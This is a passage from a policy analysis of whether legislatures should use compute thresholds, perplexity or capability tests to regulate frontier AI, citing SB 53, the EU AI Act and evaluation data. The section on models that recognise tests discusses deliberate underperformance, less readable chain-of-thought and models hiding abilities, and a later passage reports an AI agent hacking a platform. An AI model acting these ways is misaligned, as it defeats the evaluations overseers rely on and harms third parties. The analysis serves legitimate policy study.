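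Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant challenges but neglects the role thresholds are supposed to play. This is a fair answer to part of the critique. For example, Hooker objects that two models with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. This is acceptable in a first filter, because the later tests will distinguish between them.

The argument that compute was only meant as a first filter does not answer Hooker's point about false negatives. As smaller models improve, some that need an audit will not get one because they fall below a fixed threshold. The harm from a missed model is the same whether the threshold was meant as a filter or as a measure of risk.

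Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one, so that each year the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked on an index of several measures, get extra scrutiny. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated. But in the example with 40 models, the top 10% is 4 models, so at least half of the 8 dangerous ones would not get extra scrutiny, however good the ranking was. An index of test results would also lose some of compute's appeal, because someone would have to test every model before ranking them.

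### Capability that training compute doesn't show

Developments since 2024 have weakened the filter argument more than Heim and Koessler expected. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They recommended ignoring fine-tuning compute, and thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A regulator who looked only at pre-training would probably have treated them the same.

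Kaplan (2026) makes a related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* about OpenAI's proposal that companies use pre-training loss to set voluntary limits on their models. This loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds later. Lorica notes that a limit on pre-training would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A legal threshold that counted only pre-training would create the same incentive.

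SB 53 and the EU's AI Act avoid this mistake, because both count compute used after pre-training. But a more complete total isn't necessarily a better predictor. The scaling laws behind the first premise relate performance to pre-training compute, and Heim and Koessler warned that nobody had shown the same relationship for the combined total. Two models trained with 10^26 operations each could have quite different abilities if one used almost all of them in pre-training and the other used a large share in reinforcement learning.

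Inference compute, the computation a model does each time someone uses it, is a more awkward problem. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer before answering, or by producing many answers and keeping the best. Hooker cites an estimate that a set of such techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that used these techniques could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that didn't. None of the thresholds in law counts inference compute, and a developer couldn't report it in advance because it depends partly on how much customers decide to spend.

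A third gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. A recital of the EU's AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities whose compute counts, so Hooker's claim that compute thresholds leave distillation out entirely is too strong for the EU. How much of a teacher's compute counts toward each student still depends on the accounting rule. Erben and colleagues warn that every such rule gives developers an incentive to find designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose.

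Heim co-wrote that later study, so it helps show how the defence has changed. Erben and colleagues say that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that a year earlier they probably wouldn't have anticipated the shift towards post-training. They still recommend that regulators use compute thresholds, but only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not to track a fixed level of capability over the years.

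*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues that the government faces a dilemma even if it maintains a threshold well. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses capabilities that developers can now produce with less compute. Ball thought thresholds were fine as a temporary way of getting four or five large companies to talk to the government, but unsuitable for anything long-term.

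Ball also doubts that outsiders can always check the total. A developer could split a training run among several data centres so that no single cloud company sees all of it. Transformer finds this unlikely for frontier models, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right for the leading developers. The more serious weakness is legal. Outsiders need a right to see the records, and Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators any authority to obtain data from cloud companies.

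### How many models will cross

While dangerous models may be slipping below the fixed thresholds, a growing number of models will exceed them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. It projects the world's total AI compute, with median growth of about 4.1-fold a year, and assumes that 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

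| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals, and they rise faster each year. Going by the medians, 48 models would cross 10^25 in 2028 alone, compared with 32 in 2026. If the threshold instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year, though the intervals run from 6 to 35.

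When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell inside its 90% intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals were wide and the method was fitted to data from the same years. Their database lists only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. But some of the models will never be sold in Europe or the United States, so those laws won't apply to them.

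The forecast covers regulators' workload, not how many of the 165 models will be dangerous. Under a fixed threshold, officials could spend more each year examining models that have become ordinary while seeing a smaller share of the dangerous ones, so false alarms and misses could both increase.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Until recently, the worry that a 10^26 FLOP threshold would miss models it should catch rested mostly on trends and on comparisons between small models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. He said the models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

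McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research. He said that a compute threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has favoured 10^25 for large developers.

In 2026 the 10^26 threshold missed frontier models from one of the largest developers in the world. This is direct evidence against using it to identify frontier models, which is what California's legislators wanted it for. The miss also undercuts the narrower defence Transformer offered in 2024, that new dangers would probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. A threshold could then have caught each danger when it first appeared, even if smaller models acquired the same ability later, but only if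 frontier models stayed above the threshold.

The disclosure doesn't show what share of dangerous models the threshold catches. A model can be at the frontier in programming or mathematics without being able to cause a catastrophe, and McCandlish didn't say that the models below 10^26 were dangerous or publish compute totals for individual models. Because the disclosure only covers "most" models, the largest could still be above the threshold, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), naming Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. If the largest models are also the most dangerous, the threshold may still catch them.

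Anthropic also hasn't published its accounting method. backslashN relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, but it's still unclear how the company counts a model that it built by continuing to train an older one or by distilling a larger one. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a model and later another 3 × 10^25 on turning it into a new version. The new version is above 10^26 only if the total includes the earlier work.

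This case weakens the premise that outsiders can check compute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered the guess after the statement. Developers keep these totals secret for competitive reasons, so even a careful outsider who estimates them from prices and hardware can be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

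McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, a 10^26 threshold may still catch most of the competitors' frontier models for now, but it would miss the most efficient developer first. This is a weakness in a filter, because efficient methods tend to spread. The disclosure also suggests that Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26 could prove too high if other developers can also reach the frontier with smaller training runs.

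### Whether the law has a second way in

A filter that misses a model does less damage if the law has another way to bring that model into scope. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

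Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they say that the EU's threshold doesn't need to be perfect. In the invented example, the threshold catches only 2 of the 8 dangerous models. A regulator that found and designated 3 of the other 6 would raise the sensitivity from 25% to 62.5%.

The regulator would have to find them, however, so its power to designate depends on its staff and information. A provider below 10^25 has no duty to notify the Commission that its model may pose systemic risk. The Commission can draw on published test results and on the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep from a much lower level of compute. But Heim and Koessler noted that the Act doesn't define when capabilities or impact count as "equivalent", and that the compute threshold was the most concrete of the Act's criteria for classifying a model as a systemic risk.

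Some versions of SB 1047 also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold, according to Transformer, which called this "a bit of a fudge". Developers would have had to judge whether a model was similar enough, but the law would still have covered a dangerous model if a more efficient algorithm had let them train it with less compute than the threshold.

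SB 53 gives no agency the power to designate a model below 10^26. New York and Illinois use the same figure. Yearly recommendations from California's Department of Technology may lead the legislature to change the threshold, but that takes a new law. A lower threshold would also apply to harmless models as well as the one that caused concern. The EU can act on a single model, and its Commission can also change the general threshold without a new act of parliament.

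SB 53 reduces the problem by regulating developers as well as models. A large company with one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework, even if most of its models are below it. But the law requires a report with a new model only if that model itself crosses 10^26.

So the defence works well for false alarms in all of these laws, and best where the duties are light. For misses, it depends on whether the law can also cover models below the threshold. A California developer whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53, even if its own tests show that the model can help someone build a weapon. Compute alone then determines how the law treats that model, although Heim and Koessler said compute was too crude to be the final test.

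## What a validated measure would be and how far away it is

A legislature that waits for a validated measure wants one that can show how dangerous a model is, which compute can't do. Such a measure needs evidence on four points. Different testers who examine the same model must get about the same score. A high score must show that the model has the ability being tested, and how much harm that ability leads to must be known. The score must also stay informative after the law attaches duties to it, since developers will then have a reason to want a lower one.

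### A simulated attack on a company

Cyberattacks are a good place to start because they are common enough for researchers to collect data on the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) looked for minimum thresholds that all the leading AI companies could share, and compared the available tests of hacking ability. It chose TLO, in which a model has to take over a simulated corporate network by completing a chain of 32 steps. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked successive models on this test.

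| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions | Range for the true completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
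| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The ranges are exact 95% confidence intervals, and they are wide because there were only ten attempts. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded 3 completions in 10 instead of 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Results also depend on how much text the model may read and write during the attack. Raising that limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never finishes under one limit might finish under a higher one. Anterola and colleagues would therefore set the token limit, the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance. Nobody has yet replicated the results independently.

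They propose counting a model as having crossed the threshold when the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero, so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero (at about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so one attempt can still decide it. The opposite error is also likely, because a model that can complete the chain 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

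The link between score and ability is decent but incomplete. TLO requires a long sequence of actions, as a real intrusion does, whereas many older tests consist of separate puzzles. But every model gets the same fixed route into the network, so scores are little evidence of how well a model would find its own. Hacking also involves several skills that don't improve together. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), but its lead at finding flaws was less clear.

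Scores reported under the same test name may not be comparable. On the full version of CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, the best models succeed about 20% of the time. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but it used a subset of the tasks and its own software.

### From ability to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues then try to convert ability into money. For each kind of attack, they estimate

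expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the damage from a success. They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences for all kinds of attack. Finally they multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers and lower if only vetted customers can use it. It can be above 1 for published weights, since attackers can then strip out the safeguards.

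Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million a year. If vetting cut criminals' access to the model to a tenth, the model would add only $12.5 million.

The real inputs are much less certain. The estimated total for cybercrime without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines a survey of 27 earlier estimates with surveys of victims and figures for security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues supplied most of the other numbers themselves, including how the harm divides among types of attacker and how much each release condition reduces it. They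 describe all their values as illustrative.

They compare the result with $1 billion, the damage figure in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. To keep the added harm of a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year. Uncertainty about existing cybercrime alone means the added harm could range from about $13 billion to $134 billion, and the permitted access from about 7.5% down to 0.75%.

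The method gives a fairly firm answer that damage from public release would exceed $1 billion across the whole range, provided the other assumptions are roughly right. It gives only a weak answer on whether restricting the model to vetted customers is enough, because that depends on numbers nobody has measured, such as how often criminals get through the vetting. The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, because the law's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, while the method estimates a yearly total.

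Anterola and colleagues say their proposed threshold would still hold if the dollar figures changed, because it is based on the change from no full completions to some. That is sensible, but it makes the proposal a capability threshold without a validated link to harm.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the kind of experiment that would help. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model improves their success rate. Such a trial isolates what the AI contributes, which a written exam can't do, but it can't show how often the novices would succeed with a real pathogen. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues would measure the rate of AI progress, establish its trend,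 and check whether a new model departs from it, instead of estimating harm.

The companies' own thresholds are no closer to a common measure. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic never set a threshold for its cyber category, which it dropped in February 2026.

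### Models that recognise tests

A developer that wants a low score can give the model a small budget or poor software, and fixed test conditions mostly prevent that. It is harder to deal with a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test.

Recent models are better at recognising tests. Anthropic runs automated audits for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developer did not intend. Among four models it trained at about the same time, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result but also scored highest for awareness of being tested, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the model's good behaviour may therefore be a response to being tested.

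Testers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable too. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found its models can do more tasks without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less readable. When told to, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 can control what its written reasoning shows better than earlier models could. These findings weaken the evidence that models aren't hiding dangerous abilities, though they don't prove that models are.

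Even a small risk of deliberate failure makes failing a test much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that 8 of 40 new models could attack real companies, and that these 8 complete TLO in half of their attempts while the others never do. If a model fails ten times in a row, the chance that it is dangerous is only about 1 in 4,000. But if a dangerous model has a 10% chance of recognising the test and deliberately failing all ten attempts, that chance rises to about 1 in 40.

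A success is better evidence than a failure, because a model can't pass a test that is beyond it unless it cheats.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's ability to do AI research is growing quickly and getting harder to measure. They wrote the paper for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

### What experts thought in 2024

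The best evidence on expert opinion is two years old. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements on a five-point scale for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, and the other 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Every question was optional, and only about 113 people were still answering by the end.

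The experts broadly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They wanted different thresholds for different purposes, such as deciding which models need more scrutiny and which ones a developer may release. They also widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't be used to decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk.

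Respondents disagreed about what compute should be used for instead, how to justify any particular number, and how many levels there should be. Some doubted that thresholds suit advanced AI at all. The survey may understate that doubt because it included no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions could have implied that they were.

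The respondents also agreed that reliable ways to estimate risk were lacking, that capability tests had serious limits, and that companies might understate risks to stay below a threshold. None of the 13 groups of questions covered how long it would take to fix these problems. The survey supports the view that existing measures are weak, but it gives no reason to expect a good one within three or even ten years.

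### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed its own measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The proposal is a current example of a crude measure put forward before anyone has validated it.

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text. If these are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

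log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the pre-training loss in scaling laws, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732.

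Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, quoted at length in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought.

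Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number that reflects broad ability, it doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for.

There may not be much time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), also for METR, calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. The trend could be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) describes it as probably real, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has doubts about the shape of the curve and that OpenAI admits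 its text sample is small.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea part of a broader plan, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested using Pachocki's measure for these limits.

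Critics first questioned whether the measure was repeatable. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error (the sum in the formula) of 60. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.6 and 0.4. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, because one can divide the total error by the number of characters instead. Companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

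Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He praised loss as a research tool but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, which is already clear from GPT-4o and o3 and clearer from two more OpenAI models. The figures below are from 机器之心. The capability scores are on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale.

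| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, even though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

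Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. A developer could change how training winds down, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To get a lower capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but concedes that a developer who tried could easily do it. This matters more for a binding rule than for research, because only the rule gives developers a motive to game it.

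The third drawback, which Lorica also noted, is the added incentive to rely on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence that this could be more dangerous is the audit in which misalignment scores fell as the underlying models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the best score. Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary. The audit is unvalidated, like the measure it is used to argue against, and Fable was also the model most aware of being tested.

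That is also true, to a lesser extent, of the capability index. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine how far apart two scores are. It adds that when two measures speed up together, they may share a flaw rather than confirm each other. But Kaplan's first argument needs only the ranking of the models, not the distances between them, and it is hard to believe that o3 was no more capable than GPT-4o.

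Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress if everyone obeyed it. Among models with published weights, capability scores at a constant perplexity still rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A limit might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies, which would put far more effort into the later stages of training if the first stage were capped.

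Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working at the companies would test unreleased models. This covers more of the problem than perplexity does, but none of the additions has an established link to harm. The companies would still have to decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

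Even so, perplexity may be an improvement on compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks loss reflects a model's capability much better than total training compute does. One METR employee quoted by thezvi also prefers perplexity, because efficiency gains now drive so much of the progress. A legislature that rejected perplexity as unvalidated but kept its 10^26 compute threshold would be keeping the worse of two unvalidated measures.

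### Whether the wait ends

Waiting is worthwhile only if a better measure arrives, and one may never arrive if validation requires observing the harm. Suppose each dangerous model has a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With 8 such models in use, researchers would have to watch for more than seven years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. By then companies would have replaced all 8 models, and the evidence would have come from a disaster that the law was meant to prevent.

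Models may also improve faster than researchers can validate tests. On TLO, the best result went from no full completions in February 2026 to 6 in 10 for a model released in April. MMLU, an older test, stayed useful for longer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best scores on it rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so there was little room left to improve. A test is most useful while models score in the middle of its range, and for hacking that period could be shorter than the time a legislature needs to pass a bill.

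The same difficulty affects plans to pause. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after reaching a limit, or is likely to find out soon.

A long wait for a validated measure favours a crude threshold that somebody keeps up to date. In the worked example, acting early lost $100 million with a three-year wait and would gain $600 million with a ten-year wait, assuming the threshold is worth $100 million every year. If its value instead fell by $50 million a year as more efficient models slipped under it, it would produce $150 million before becoming worthless, however long the wait. That is far less than the $400 million expected cost of lock-in and backlash.

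Partial validation can also be useful. Researchers can check whether a test gives repeatable results without waiting for anyone to be harmed. They can run trials with novices, and for cyberattacks they can compare test scores with a large and growing number of real incidents. TLO falls short on all four points, yet it clearly separates the models of April 2026 from those of a few months earlier. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI and the AI Security Institute independently identified an important change in capability at the same point.

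How much validation is possible depends on the danger. For cyberattacks, researchers could plausibly develop a reasonably good measure within a few years if they get access to incident data and keep making harder tests. For engineered pandemics, it may never be possible to measure how a model's abilities translate into real harm, so a legislature that insists on such a measure may never act. It could instead accept partial evidence, imposing extra duties when a model succeeds on a good test without treating failure as proof that the model is safe.

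## Whether early thresholds build capacity, data and norms

In the worked example, acting early broke even if it brought the validated measure forward by four months. Supporters of early thresholds expect gains of this kind because a government with a threshold to enforce has to hire people who understand AI models, and the reports those people receive should help lawmakers write better rules. Supporters also expect safety work to become normal among developers once a law requires it, which would help the crude threshold prevent more harm. In the example, preventing another $34 million of harm a year would be enough to break even without any learning.

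The EU's threshold has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, so there is now some evidence on all of this.

### Staff and budgets

The European Commission launched its AI Office in 2024 to carry out the AI Act. In autumn 2025, soon after the duties on general-purpose models took effect, the office had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The reasons included a hiring process that took months, a rule that staff must be EU citizens, and pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures.

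The office has grown since, though not quickly. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary answer that the office had over 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July, so the two counts may use different definitions. The units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models together had 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027 and has appointed a scientific adviser and a panel of 60 outside experts.

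Filling all those posts would bring the two units to about 111 people. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold accounts for only part of this growth, because the office also oversees other parts of the Act and can demand documents about any general-purpose model, even one far below the threshold. But its staff do use the threshold to decide where to look harder. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

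California has built much less. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and risk summaries under SB 53. It also proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice. The same budget proposed slightly more for the Office of Emergency Services to help cities and counties plan the evacuation of household pets, at three positions and $668,000. Committee staff recommended in March that senators leave the SB 53 items open, so the final figures may differ.

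Neither item mentions testing models, but the state has gained some expertise. Michael Chen, who worked with Ziosi and others on the Carnegie report about SB 53, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory threshold to enforce, yet it built up faster than its counterparts in the EU and California. The government launched it in 2023 with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office, and by August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. Transformer attributes this partly to the institute's freedom to hire people of nearly any nationality and pay them more than ordinary civil servants. The institute's *About* page gives its funding as £66 million a year, roughly 30 times what California's governor proposed to spend on SB 53. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according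 to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| | EU AI Office | California | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in law | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | None |
| Staff | Over 140, about 71 of them in the two main units for advanced models | 10 positions proposed for SB 53 | About 250 in August 2025 |
| Funding | €46.5 million at the start | About $2.8 million proposed for 2026–27 | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced |
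| Access to models | Can require it since August 2026 | No power to require it under SB 53 | Developers decide |

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. It had also developed a test for early signs that a model can copy itself, and was experimenting with ways to detect models that hide their abilities. Other governments and companies use its free testing software. The institute also produced the comparison of models on TLO, the simulated attack on a company. So one of the best available steps towards a validated measure came from a body without a threshold. Money and freedom in hiring seem to matter more than having a threshold.

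The UK institute cannot compel developers to give it access, though good relations with them served it well at first. It tested Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, while the question of whether the EU's AI Office had access went unanswered, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access and was in talks with OpenAI about a different model. The EU's threshold had been in force for nine months by then, but because it came without a power to require access, it had achieved less than the UK's voluntary requests.

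Since August 2, the Commission has been able to require access. A month later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first, although it gave access to similar US organisations. The institute had no legal remedy. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying a Financial Times story, calls the exclusion the first of its kind.

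Reporting schemes can be fragile, as the United States found under Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024 and that September proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from those training models above 10^26 operations. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the reporting ended. The department's AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The order helped bring about the institute, which the department set up partly to do work the order required, but the compute threshold contributed little because the testing didn't depend on it.

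### What governments have learned from disclosures

The reports that SB 53 requires with each new model mostly contain basic details, such as the release date and a way to contact the developer. Large developers' safety frameworks contain more, but often little that is new. Anthropic's framework, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, which are largely the same topics as in its existing policies.

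Incident reports should be more useful, because companies have less reason to volunteer bad news. The public hasn't seen an official summary yet. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries by January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The summaries will also leave out a lot. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not qualify.

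Anonymised summaries may not help much with validation either, because a researcher testing whether TLO scores predict real attacks needs to know which model each incident involved.

New York and Illinois passed their laws before any of California's incident data was public. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act before SB 53 had taken effect. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired both laws, but the two states were copying its text and had not yet learned anything from the reports filed under it.

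The EU's Code of Practice asks for fuller disclosure. Its signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. Most of this stays with the office, so outsiders can't easily judge its quality. The office was dissatisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about incidents last summer, including one in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It formally asked both companies for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

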